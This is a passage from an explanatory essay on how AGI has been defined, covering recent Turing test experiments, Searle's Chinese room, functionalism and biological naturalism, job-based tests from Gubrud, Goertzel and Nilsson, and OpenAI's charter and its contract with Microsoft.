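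*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) makes a better criticism, that the people in these experiments had little reason to try. Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for a correct verdict, didn't check that players understood the game, and had everyone switch between judging and being judged. Rahimov and colleagues think it a bad sign that judges took ELIZA for the human about a quarter of the time. Jones and Bergen admit that some judges may have been careless, but say that many chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

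Rahimov and colleagues ran an easy test and a stricter one. In the easy test, people chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always an AI. In the stricter one, a judge who had passed a short quiz on the instructions talked to a person and an AI together for five minutes. If the judge was right, the judge and the human witness each earned an extra 50 cents, which doubled their pay. An off-the-shelf language model passed the easy test and failed the stricter one. This shows how much the set-up matters, but the tests differed in too many ways to tell how much the money contributed.

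Rahimov and colleagues also argue that no machine should ever score above 50 per cent, because nothing can be more like a human than a human. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like, and some real people fit that idea badly. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

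The persona prompt raises the question of who deserves credit for passing. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A newer model has since done both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked it to write the prompt itself for a test in Finnish in May 2026. Its prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35, with instructions to hesitate, forget details and avoid lists. The stated aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to pass for an ordinary person.

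Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, because there is far less Finnish than English for it to learn from and everyday Finnish differs sharply from the written language. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With only 36 games, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. The judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were right twice.

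Judges with special knowledge may be better at spotting machines. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Speech was also harder to fake than text in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73 per cent of the time. Nobody has reported a long three-party test with well-paid judges who are experts at recognising AI, which would be the hardest kind of test for a machine to pass.

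### What a pass is evidence for

These experiments are good evidence that a language model with suitable instructions can pass for a person in a short typed conversation with a stranger. Jones and Bergen stress that this matters for fraud. The experiments are much weaker evidence of general intelligence. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it played a shy young person who used slang, though the persona did not change its knowledge or reasoning ability. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human a machine seems, and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. Most researchers agreed at least that the pass did not mark the arrival of AGI, though some people use it to argue that AGI already exists.

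To others, this looks like changing the standard after the fact. The Turing test was AI's best-known goal for decades, and once machines reached it, researchers decided that it measured something else. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark. The Loebner Prize is a precedent. According to Temtsin and colleagues, its organisers originally offered $100,000 for passing a Turing test but later required a robot body as well, partly because chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought.

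The complaint is fair against anyone who accepted the test until a machine passed it, but not against Block or Hayes and Ford, who rejected the test decades earlier. French is a harder case, because he accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent. But he had in mind a judge who would ask his survey questions, and the judges in these experiments mostly asked the witnesses about their day.

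## Strong AI, and whether a mind must be built like a human brain

Judges in a Turing test see only what a machine types. Many researchers and philosophers have also wanted to know what produces the answers, some because they were trying to build a mind and others because they doubted that good answers were enough.

### General intelligent action

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, who wrote some of the first AI programs, won computing's Turing Award in 1975. In their prize lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed what a machine needs to be intelligent and called their proposal the physical symbol system hypothesis.

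A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into structures called expressions. It can create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. If an expression designates one of the system's own processes, the system can carry out that process. On an ordinary computer, a file's name designates the file, and a line of a program designates a step the machine can perform.

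The hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that analysis will show anything generally intelligent, including a person, to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". A system with that scope can act in any real situation in a way that suits its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

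This definition is based on competence and is two decades older than the term AGI. It requires abilities as broad as a person's but leaves the level of performance vague, since Newell and Simon don't say what the limits of speed and complexity are.

Newell and Simon kept the definition separate from their claim about how intelligence works. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and said that it could be false. To show that symbol systems were sufficient for intelligence, they pointed to programs for chess, language and vision. Chess programs at first only played legal moves, but within 10 or 15 years they were competing with serious amateurs. To show that symbol systems were necessary, Newell and Simon relied on psychology. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote programs that worked in the same way. Newell and Simon also counted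 the lack of an equally specific rival theory as evidence for the hypothesis.

That last argument is weaker now, because today's language models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in billions of numerical connection strengths instead of the expressions Newell and Simon had in mind. A defender can answer that these networks run on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems. But if that is enough to confirm the hypothesis, then the hypothesis explains very little about what makes the networks intelligent.

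### The Chinese room

In 1963, Newell and Simon claimed that a programmed computer's cognition is exactly the same kind of thing as a person's. Searle (1980) liked how straightforward this was and set out to refute it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He called the position strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them too. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that the computer is only a powerful tool for studying the mind.

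His example was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers as a person would, although the answer isn't stated in the story. It can do this because it has what Schank called a script, which is stored general information about what happens in restaurants.

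Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first by the shapes of the characters alone. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what characters to send back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the rules "a program" and the characters he sends back "answers".

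Eventually, he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. From the outside, his answers to questions about English stories are equally good, but he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either. He adds that its understanding would be zero, not partial like his own understanding of German.

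Searle's argument goes further than Block's argument about the lookup machine because it applies to any program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces his case to two claims. The first is that brains cause minds. The second is that syntax (the rules for handling symbols by their form) isn't enough for semantics (what the symbols mean).

Searle tried the example on AI researchers and labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The systems reply, from Berkeley, holds that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of this and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. To the suggestion that a subsystem within him does, Searle replies that it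 knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", while the part of him that understands English knows that the story is about hamburgers. He also thinks the systems reply proves too much, because his stomach processes information at some level of description and nobody believes that it understands anything.

Searle's answer is weaker than he thought. He argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese then nothing in him can, but a part often has properties that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart is a pump, but the man isn't. When Searle describes the subsystem as knowing only the order of the squiggles, he assumes what his opponents deny. He accuses them of begging the question too, with some justification, because their only reason for thinking the system understands is that it runs a program and gives the right answers.

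The example also depends on readers picturing a man with a rulebook. A large language model can perform hundreds of billions of arithmetic operations to produce one word. At one operation a second, the man would need thousands of years for each word of his answer. People's intuitions about such a man may therefore be unreliable, though this doesn't refute Searle.

In the robot reply, from Yale, the computer sits inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection to real hamburgers. Searle says this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He imagines himself inside the robot, following the same kind of rules. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and has learned no Chinese.

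Researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. Searle found this brain-simulator reply odd, because he had thought the point of strong AI was that researchers could explain the mind without first understanding the brain. In response, he imagines the man in the Chinese room operating a huge set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. The man looks up which valves to turn, and once he has turned them all, the Chinese answers come out. Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out their power to cause mental states.

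Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like a person, people could not resist believing that it had a mind, as long as they knew nothing more about it. He thinks they would change their minds if they learned that a formal program explained everything it did. Turing thought it only fair to judge machines as people judge each other, by how they talk. Searle replies to this kind of argument that he is asking what people attribute to others when they say that others understand, not how they know it.

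### How "strong AI" changed its meaning

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't limit what machines can do, since he assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. Yet "strong AI" later came to refer to machines with broad abilities. In a Forbes article of August 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" (The Kurzweil Library, *Long Live AI*, 2005). He contrasted it with "narrow" AI. His examples of narrow AI, in an extract on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, include programs that diagnose heart disease and land aeroplanes.

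Kurzweil's forecast shows how much the subject had changed. He estimated that a functional equivalent of the whole brain would need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and that this much computing power would cost $1,000 by around 2020. He said the remaining controversy was about the algorithms, whereas Searle held that no amount of computing power and no algorithm could be enough by itself to produce a mind. The meaning of "weak AI" has changed too, and the term now usually refers to a program that does one job, rarely to the use of computers to study the mind.

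Even if Searle was right that strong AI is impossible, it doesn't follow that AGI is impossible, because "strong AI" had a different meaning when he used it than it does as another name for AGI. He argued that a program can't be enough for a mind, which leaves open what machines can do. A Chinese room that kept perfect accounts without understanding them would still put accountants out of work.

It is also a mistake to conclude that a machine has a mind from the fact alone that it can do everything people can. Such a machine would be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, but to show that it has a mind, we would need a further argument that the right abilities, or the right program, are enough for a mind.

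### Function and biology

The usual argument that a program could be enough for a mind starts from functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on what a system does and how it is organised, whatever it is made of. As the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), they identify a mental state by how it interacts with the senses, behaviour and other mental states. Pain, for example, might be whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing and a wish for it to stop.

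If that is right, the same mental state could occur in very different materials, which philosophers call multiple realisability. This idea explains how an octopus could feel pain even though its nervous system is very unlike a human's. It doesn't imply that every material will do, because some materials may be unsuitable for making minds, just as some are unsuitable for making clocks.

Functionalism differs from a competence-based definition because functionalists also care about what happens between the question and the answer. Two machines that always give the same answers could have different internal organisations and therefore different mental states, so a functionalist can agree with Block that his lookup machine has no mind. Computational functionalists add that the relevant organisation is a computation, so running the right program is enough for a mind. This is essentially what Searle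 meant by strong AI.

Searle argued that brains produce understanding through their particular chemistry and physical structure, as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis, and that a machine would need "causal powers" equal to the brain's to understand anything. He allowed that materials other than neurons might have these powers. Martians might have minds with brains made of different stuff, he wrote, and an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one could obviously think. But he saw no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, since simulating lactation produces no milk and simulating a rainstorm leaves nobody wet.

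A commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth, who uses the rainstorm example himself, accepts that simulating a computation is a way of carrying it out. These examples can't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition.

Searle's causal powers don't help decide whether a mind must be built like a human brain, because he identifies them only by what they produce. An engineer told to include whatever in the brain causes understanding wouldn't know what to build. An inspector couldn't check the result either, since a machine without the powers might give all the same answers as one with them.

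Seth defends biological naturalism, by which he means the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He points out that a program can move unchanged from one computer to another, whereas nobody has found a similar division between software and hardware in the brain. For instance, a neuron that fires may be protecting itself from a build-up of damaging chemicals as well as sending a signal. Neurons also communicate through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it in an impractical number of places.

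These details matter because of a well-known thought experiment in favour of functionalism, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems strange that their consciousness should fade, so functionalists conclude that silicon can support consciousness. Seth and the critics he cites doubt that any silicon part could respond exactly as a neuron does. Block, one of these critics, adds that the argument is circular, because if consciousness does depend on the material, it would change during the operation whatever the person said.

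Seth also proposes that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives from the world and from inside the body, and corrects its errors, largely to keep the body alive. He thinks conscious experience grows out of this process. In living things, the process extends down to single cells, which maintain and rebuild themselves in a way that computers do not.

Even people sympathetic to Seth's view disagree about which part of biology matters. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the defence of biological naturalism but thinks the emphasis on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, observes that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, discusses hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and expresses doubt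 that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious thing could be made of.

Most of this concerns consciousness rather than intelligence, and whether AGI has to be conscious is a separate question. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do. He accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may itself be intelligent, and that computers do play chess, even without understanding the game as a human does. He also says some kinds of intelligence might depend so closely on living material that no computer could reproduce them.

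Some biological naturalists expect a limit on what computers can achieve. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes one version of this view, which says that computers of familiar kinds can't reach some type or degree of sophistication that consciousness requires. He doesn't find it entirely compelling. If this version predicts that machines will fail at particular tasks, people can test it by giving machines those tasks. If a biological naturalist instead grants that a machine could do everything a person does and denies only that it would be conscious, a competence-based definition of AGI doesn't need to change.

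### Copying a brain

An engineer who doesn't know which features of the brain matter could try to copy all of them. Brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Searle used his water-pipe example to argue that such a model would understand nothing, while a computational functionalist would expect it to have a mind if it reproduced the right computations. Seth distinguishes such a model from a physical device that shares more of the brain's properties. The extreme case is a physically identical replica, which would have whatever the original had, including consciousness.

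Copying guarantees a likeness but doesn't show which parts are important. Someone who traces a handwritten letter in a language they can't read produces a letter with the same meaning, but doesn't learn which strokes belong to the spelling and which to the handwriting. To know what they could leave out, they would need a theory of how the script works.

Seth uses an example from electronics to show how hard it can be to guess what matters. Adrian Thompson used a method modelled on evolution to configure chips for various functions, instead of designing the circuits himself. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on room temperature, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set at different temperatures. A wiring diagram of one of these chips would have left out something the chip needed to work.

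Brains evolved too, and may be full of such dependencies. Seth suggests that researchers could look for them by measuring whether knowing what happens inside individual cells improves a prediction based on some broader pattern of activity. If it doesn't, a copy may be able to leave out those details. Computers are designed so that programmers can ignore the physics of the chip, but how far anyone can ignore the details of a brain is an open question.

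Even a perfect emulation of a human brain would be a poor basis for defining AGI. The definition would exclude every machine that worked differently, as a definition of flight that required feathers would exclude aeroplanes. The emulation would also have the same abilities as the person whose brain was copied, so if that person couldn't do fractions, the emulation couldn't either.

### The same answers from a different process

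Thompson's chips suggest a better reason to care about what is inside a machine: different processes can produce equal results, and the difference may show only when conditions change. Two chips might give the same output in a warm laboratory, although only one would work in an unheated garage. Similarly, a child who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 times 12 and a child who knows how to multiply will get the same marks until someone asks for 13 times 17.

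This argument doesn't depend on any view about minds, so people who care only about competence have reason to accept it. They want a machine that can do most tasks, but an examiner can test it on only a small sample of them.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of difference in how language models judge news sites. They gave six models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, the home-page text of 2,286 English-language sites. NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by fixed criteria, considered 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The researchers asked each model whether each site was reliable, without defining the word, and asked for keywords that supported its answer.

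The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites, but less often on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rejection rates, rating 32 and 35 per cent of the reliable sites as unreliable. Reliable sites with right-wing politics were more likely to be rejected. Keywords for the sites that the models rated unreliable often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while "local news" was common for those they rated reliable.

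Loru and colleagues then gave models only a site's web address. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the page. GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79, so reading the page hardly helped it. Loru and colleagues infer that the models may rely on word associations and prior knowledge of a site instead of assessing its content. They call the resulting danger "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking.

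A second experiment compared the process more directly. Fifty people without special expertise and a set of software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure with Italian news sites. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read the home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Some sites blocked the agents, which left 27 that both groups judged.

People and agents nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about who owned the site, which people rarely chose and often put last. People paid more attention to manipulative language and professional writing. The agents rejected every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also 77 per cent of the sites that people trusted. People's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's.

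The study suggests that the same answers can come from a different process, but it doesn't quite show this. In the first experiment, the models often agreed with NewsGuard's experts, but the researchers didn't observe the experts at work. In the second, the answers differed as well as the process. The choice of reference group matters as much for comparing processes as it does for comparing performance. The agents' interest in ownership was unlike that of ordinary readers but, as Loru and colleagues note, quite like the practice of professional fact-checkers.

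The evidence about process is also indirect. A model's keywords and its ranking of criteria are further outputs, and may not reveal how it reached its verdict. Judging a site by its address is also not obviously peculiar to machines, since most people who follow the news could say whether they trust the BBC without opening its home page. One of the study's co-authors wrote in Scientific American that a language model "cannot represent truth in the first place", which is a much stronger claim than the study makes and one that its two experiments don't establish.

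They also leave the second half of the argument largely untested. To find out whether the models' method fails in new conditions, someone could show them the sites of reputable newspapers that had recently changed owners and begun publishing made-up stories. A reader who checked the articles might notice, but a model or person relying on the newspaper's reputation would go on trusting it.

### What an implementation criterion can add

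Newell and Simon defined general intelligence by behaviour and proposed its mechanism as a hypothesis, which evidence could refute. Putting the mechanism in the definition removes that possibility. If "intelligent" meant "built as a symbol system", a machine of another kind could do everything a person does and still not count as intelligent, and no discovery about the machine could show that the definition was mistaken. Subasioglu and Subasioglu take this risk when they define true intelligence partly by five architectural pillars.

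Searle's account has to consider a machine's internal workings because he wants to know whether it has a mind, and he doesn't think its behaviour settles that. But nobody can use "has the causal powers of the brain" to decide whether a particular machine is AGI until someone finds out what those powers are.

A narrower criterion can usefully rule out one process without requiring the machine to resemble a brain, as Block's objection to the lookup machine does. For example, an examiner might refuse to count answers that a machine had memorised from a leaked copy of the test, just as a school would with a pupil.

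Examiners can often tell whether a machine has only memorised answers by changing the questions, without looking inside it. A machine that has only memorised the multiplication table, for example, fails when asked for a product outside it. If a machine keeps succeeding as examiners vary the wording, language and subject, they have less reason to suspect its methods. But they can't test everything, so knowing how a system works remains valuable where a rare failure could do great harm, as in a power station's control room.

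Some jobs require an AI to work the way people do. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a follow-up to the study of news sites, mentions proposals to use language models in place of human participants in social science experiments and market research. A model might match last year's survey of shoppers because it has learned which answers usually go together, but badly mispredict how shoppers will react to a product unlike anything they have seen. A company therefore has good reason to ask whether a model reaches its answers as people do if it wants to predict shoppers' reactions, and much less reason if it wants contracts drafted.

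## AGI defined by human tasks and by paid work

The first definition of AGI was nearly as practical as judging a machine by the contracts it drafts. It compared machines with people at work, as several of the best-known definitions have done since.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. In his definition, quoted in METR's short guide *AGI*, AGI systems rival the human brain, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

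Gubrud used the human brain as a standard of complexity and speed, and human work as a standard of usefulness. He added that the systems did not have to be modelled on the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Human work is the more important standard, because if a machine much simpler than a brain could do all of these tasks, it would be odd to exclude it for being too simple.

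Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began using the same term without knowing about Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 they were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the term but preferred it to the alternatives.

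One alternative was "strong AI", which Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because Searle had already given it a different meaning, and because it implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed rude to their creators and wrong about Deep Blue. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling psychology's g factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are meant to measure. A drawback, which Goertzel saw, was that no real system can be good at every kind of problem.

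Goertzel's own descriptions of AGI rely less on comparison with humans than Gubrud's does. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him as defining general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources. Goertzel (2007) describes an AGI system as one that can "reflect on itself" and "creatively learn and adapt", which fits the book's requirement of some self-understanding. Neither description mentions jobs or would help an examiner judge a particular machine, so Goertzel and others proposed practical tests.

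### Coffee, a degree and a job

In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Goertzel and his colleagues turned this into the coffee test in 2012. To pass, a robot has to enter an average American house, find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cupboard.

The coffee test measures how well a machine copes with an unfamiliar place and unfamiliar tools. Foresight Institute's *AI*, a post by a technology nonprofit, explains that coffee is only shorthand for the complexity and adaptability a machine would need. The test leaves out conversation, arithmetic and longer-term planning. It also requires hands, so a chatbot fails it however well it reasons, and so does a person paralysed from the neck down.

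A machine can also use shortcuts to pass a test of a single task. In 1958, as MIRI recounts, Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Machines later beat the best players but could do little else. Google's early self-driving car might have looked like AGI to a researcher in the 1960s, but it relied on precise maps of almost every road, which Google had made beforehand. A manufacturer could similarly prepare a robot for the coffee test by giving it the manual for every coffee machine on sale.

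Goertzel's robot student test, also from 2012, is harder to prepare for. A robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do, and get a degree. This takes years, covers many subjects, and tests learning as well as knowledge if the robot doesn't know the material when it arrives. A language model already trained on the textbooks could pass many of the exams without learning anything in class.

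University exams can also mislead when given to machines, because universities write them for people. Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that people who write tests for humans assume that everyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who sets ten questions on contract law doesn't check whether students can follow a client's rambling story, because nearly all of them can, but would have to check this with a machine. Many intelligent people also never go to university, so a machine that couldn't get a degree might still be generally intelligent.

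MIRI ranks the coffee test as probably harder than a strict Turing test, the student test as harder still, and a test based on employment as the hardest. The ranking looks doubtful now that language models write competent essays but can't physically make coffee on their own. The coffee and student tests measure such different abilities that a machine could pass either one and fail the other.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass, he says in a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably, whereas the Turing test gives only a pass or a fail. To show that he meant ordinary work, Nilsson listed 22 jobs from a national job bank, including paralegal,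 dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. He also listed housekeeping cleaner, a job that requires the abilities measured by the coffee test and many others.

The employment test covers a much wider range of abilities than making coffee or earning a degree. It still leaves out whatever people do without pay, such as bringing up their own children. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general systems that could be taught any job, but thousands of narrow machines that each do a single job would get the same score as one general machine.

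Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". But no one person does all of them, so Nilsson's standard, which is the whole workforce, is far above the level of any individual in it. MIRI concedes that this is a bit unfair, and doubts that any individual could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. It suggests that an unusually skilled person might pass nearly all of them given a whole lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train much faster.

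Nilsson's test first required machines to do the jobs. He later required only that people be able to automate them, partly because many jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. Under the later version, a union agreement or a shortage of money can't delay AGI. But a capability that nobody has used is hard to verify. MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for an American lorry driver's licence. These exams bring back the problem with tests written for people.

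Someone could accept Nilsson's employment test as a good measure of AI and still hope that nobody builds a machine that passes it. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson rejected the view that AI would only move people between kinds of jobs, because he thought it underestimated what AI could do. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's later statement that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most paid tasks, and warns of a "Turing Trap" in which wealth and power are concentrated in few hands and people without power have no way to improve their position.

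### OpenAI's charter

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson had required acceptable work, whereas the charter requires better work than people do, with little supervision. The charter doesn't specify which people, and a machine may write better advertisements than the average copywriter but worse ones than the copywriter an agency would hire. It is also unclear whether a translation program "outperforms" a professional if it is slightly less accurate but far faster and cheaper.

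"Most" could mean most workers, most hours or most pay. Suppose a town employs 60 carers and cleaners at $30,000 a year each, and 40 lawyers and programmers at $100,000 each. A machine that outperforms all the lawyers and programmers, but none of the carers and cleaners, covers 40 per cent of the work by headcount and 69 per cent by pay. If "most" refers to pay, the machine counts as AGI. If the carers' and cleaners' pay then triples, the same machine covers only 43 per cent and no longer counts as AGI.

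The words "economically valuable" cover a nursery worker who looks after children but not a father who looks after his own in the same way. They also cover physical work, though people often read the charter as if they didn't. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as or better than a human. That version is much easier to satisfy because it leaves out physical work and requires AI only to match humans, not outperform them. OpenAI has also loosened the wording in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

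The charter also does not specify which year's work counts, and work changes as machines take it over. "Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations. Machines now do practically all of that arithmetic, but it makes up a tiny part of the economy because each sum costs almost nothing. If the same happens to translation and bookkeeping, their share of economically valuable work will shrink, and the share of whatever people still do better will grow. Machines could therefore improve for decades without ever outperforming people at "most" of this work. A definition can avoid this problem by specifying the year whose work counts.

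New technology often removes the need for a task instead of doing it. Davis notes that it tends to transform a whole process, so we may learn little about how useful a machine is by comparing it with people. Email, for example, made many letters unnecessary, and a test based on a postal clerk's job, such as sorting letters, would not have measured that benefit.

A machine that outperforms people won't necessarily replace them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. Economists call this comparative advantage, and the Foresight Institute argues that it would apply even to machines that did everything better than people, as long as their relative strengths differed from ours. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, though. The institute also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says technologists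 generally agree that machines could eventually do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to survive.

### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

The charter's vagueness mattered more once money depended on its definition of AGI. The contract that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in 2019 became public as an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract uses the charter's definition with one small difference. The charter refers to "systems", so a collection of specialized systems might qualify, while the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system", which seems to require a single machine.

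Fortune reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, although it stood to gain from saying so. According to Futurism's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, people told the Journal that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft had accepted the clause in 2019 because the company was so far behind on AI. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI because of a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. That would have greatly stretched the definition, since programming is far from being most economically valuable work.

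The companies' 2023 agreement set the $100 billion profit threshold, which The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes as an addition to the charter's wording, not a replacement for it. In the passage from The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits that its earliest investors were due, so OpenAI didn't have to earn the money first. Someone would have had to forecast the profits, which depend on competitors, prices and electricity bills as well as on the technology.

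Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needs, or nothing from a general one that it gave away. METR lists another economic definition, growth of 10 per cent in the world economy. It has a similar weakness, because a general machine might arrive during a recession or in a country that restricts its use. The profit threshold makes more sense as a way to repay investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft was aiming for that return in planning documents from early 2023, which were disclosed at the trial. Reaching the threshold would therefore probably have given Microsoft about the return it wanted.

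The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 moved the final decision on whether AGI had been reached from OpenAI to an independent expert panel. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI was reached, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

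The panel removed a conflict of interest but left the definition vague. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or describe a test, so the experts would still have had to decide what "outperform" and "most" meant. According to Willison, the companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an amended agreement in a statement that doesn't mention AGI. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and runs through 2032. Willison and The Verge both infer that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. This seems right, because the licence and OpenAI's payments now depend on dates and a sum of money, which a court can check.

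OpenAI was also relying less on the term elsewhere. Its 2018 charter mentioned AGI 12 times, according to Index.vn, and the principles it published in April 2026 emphasize it much less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new document as focused more on the present.

At the trial, Musk alleged that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. But the lawyers hardly discussed what AGI was, according to The Information. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

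### An undefined term in US law

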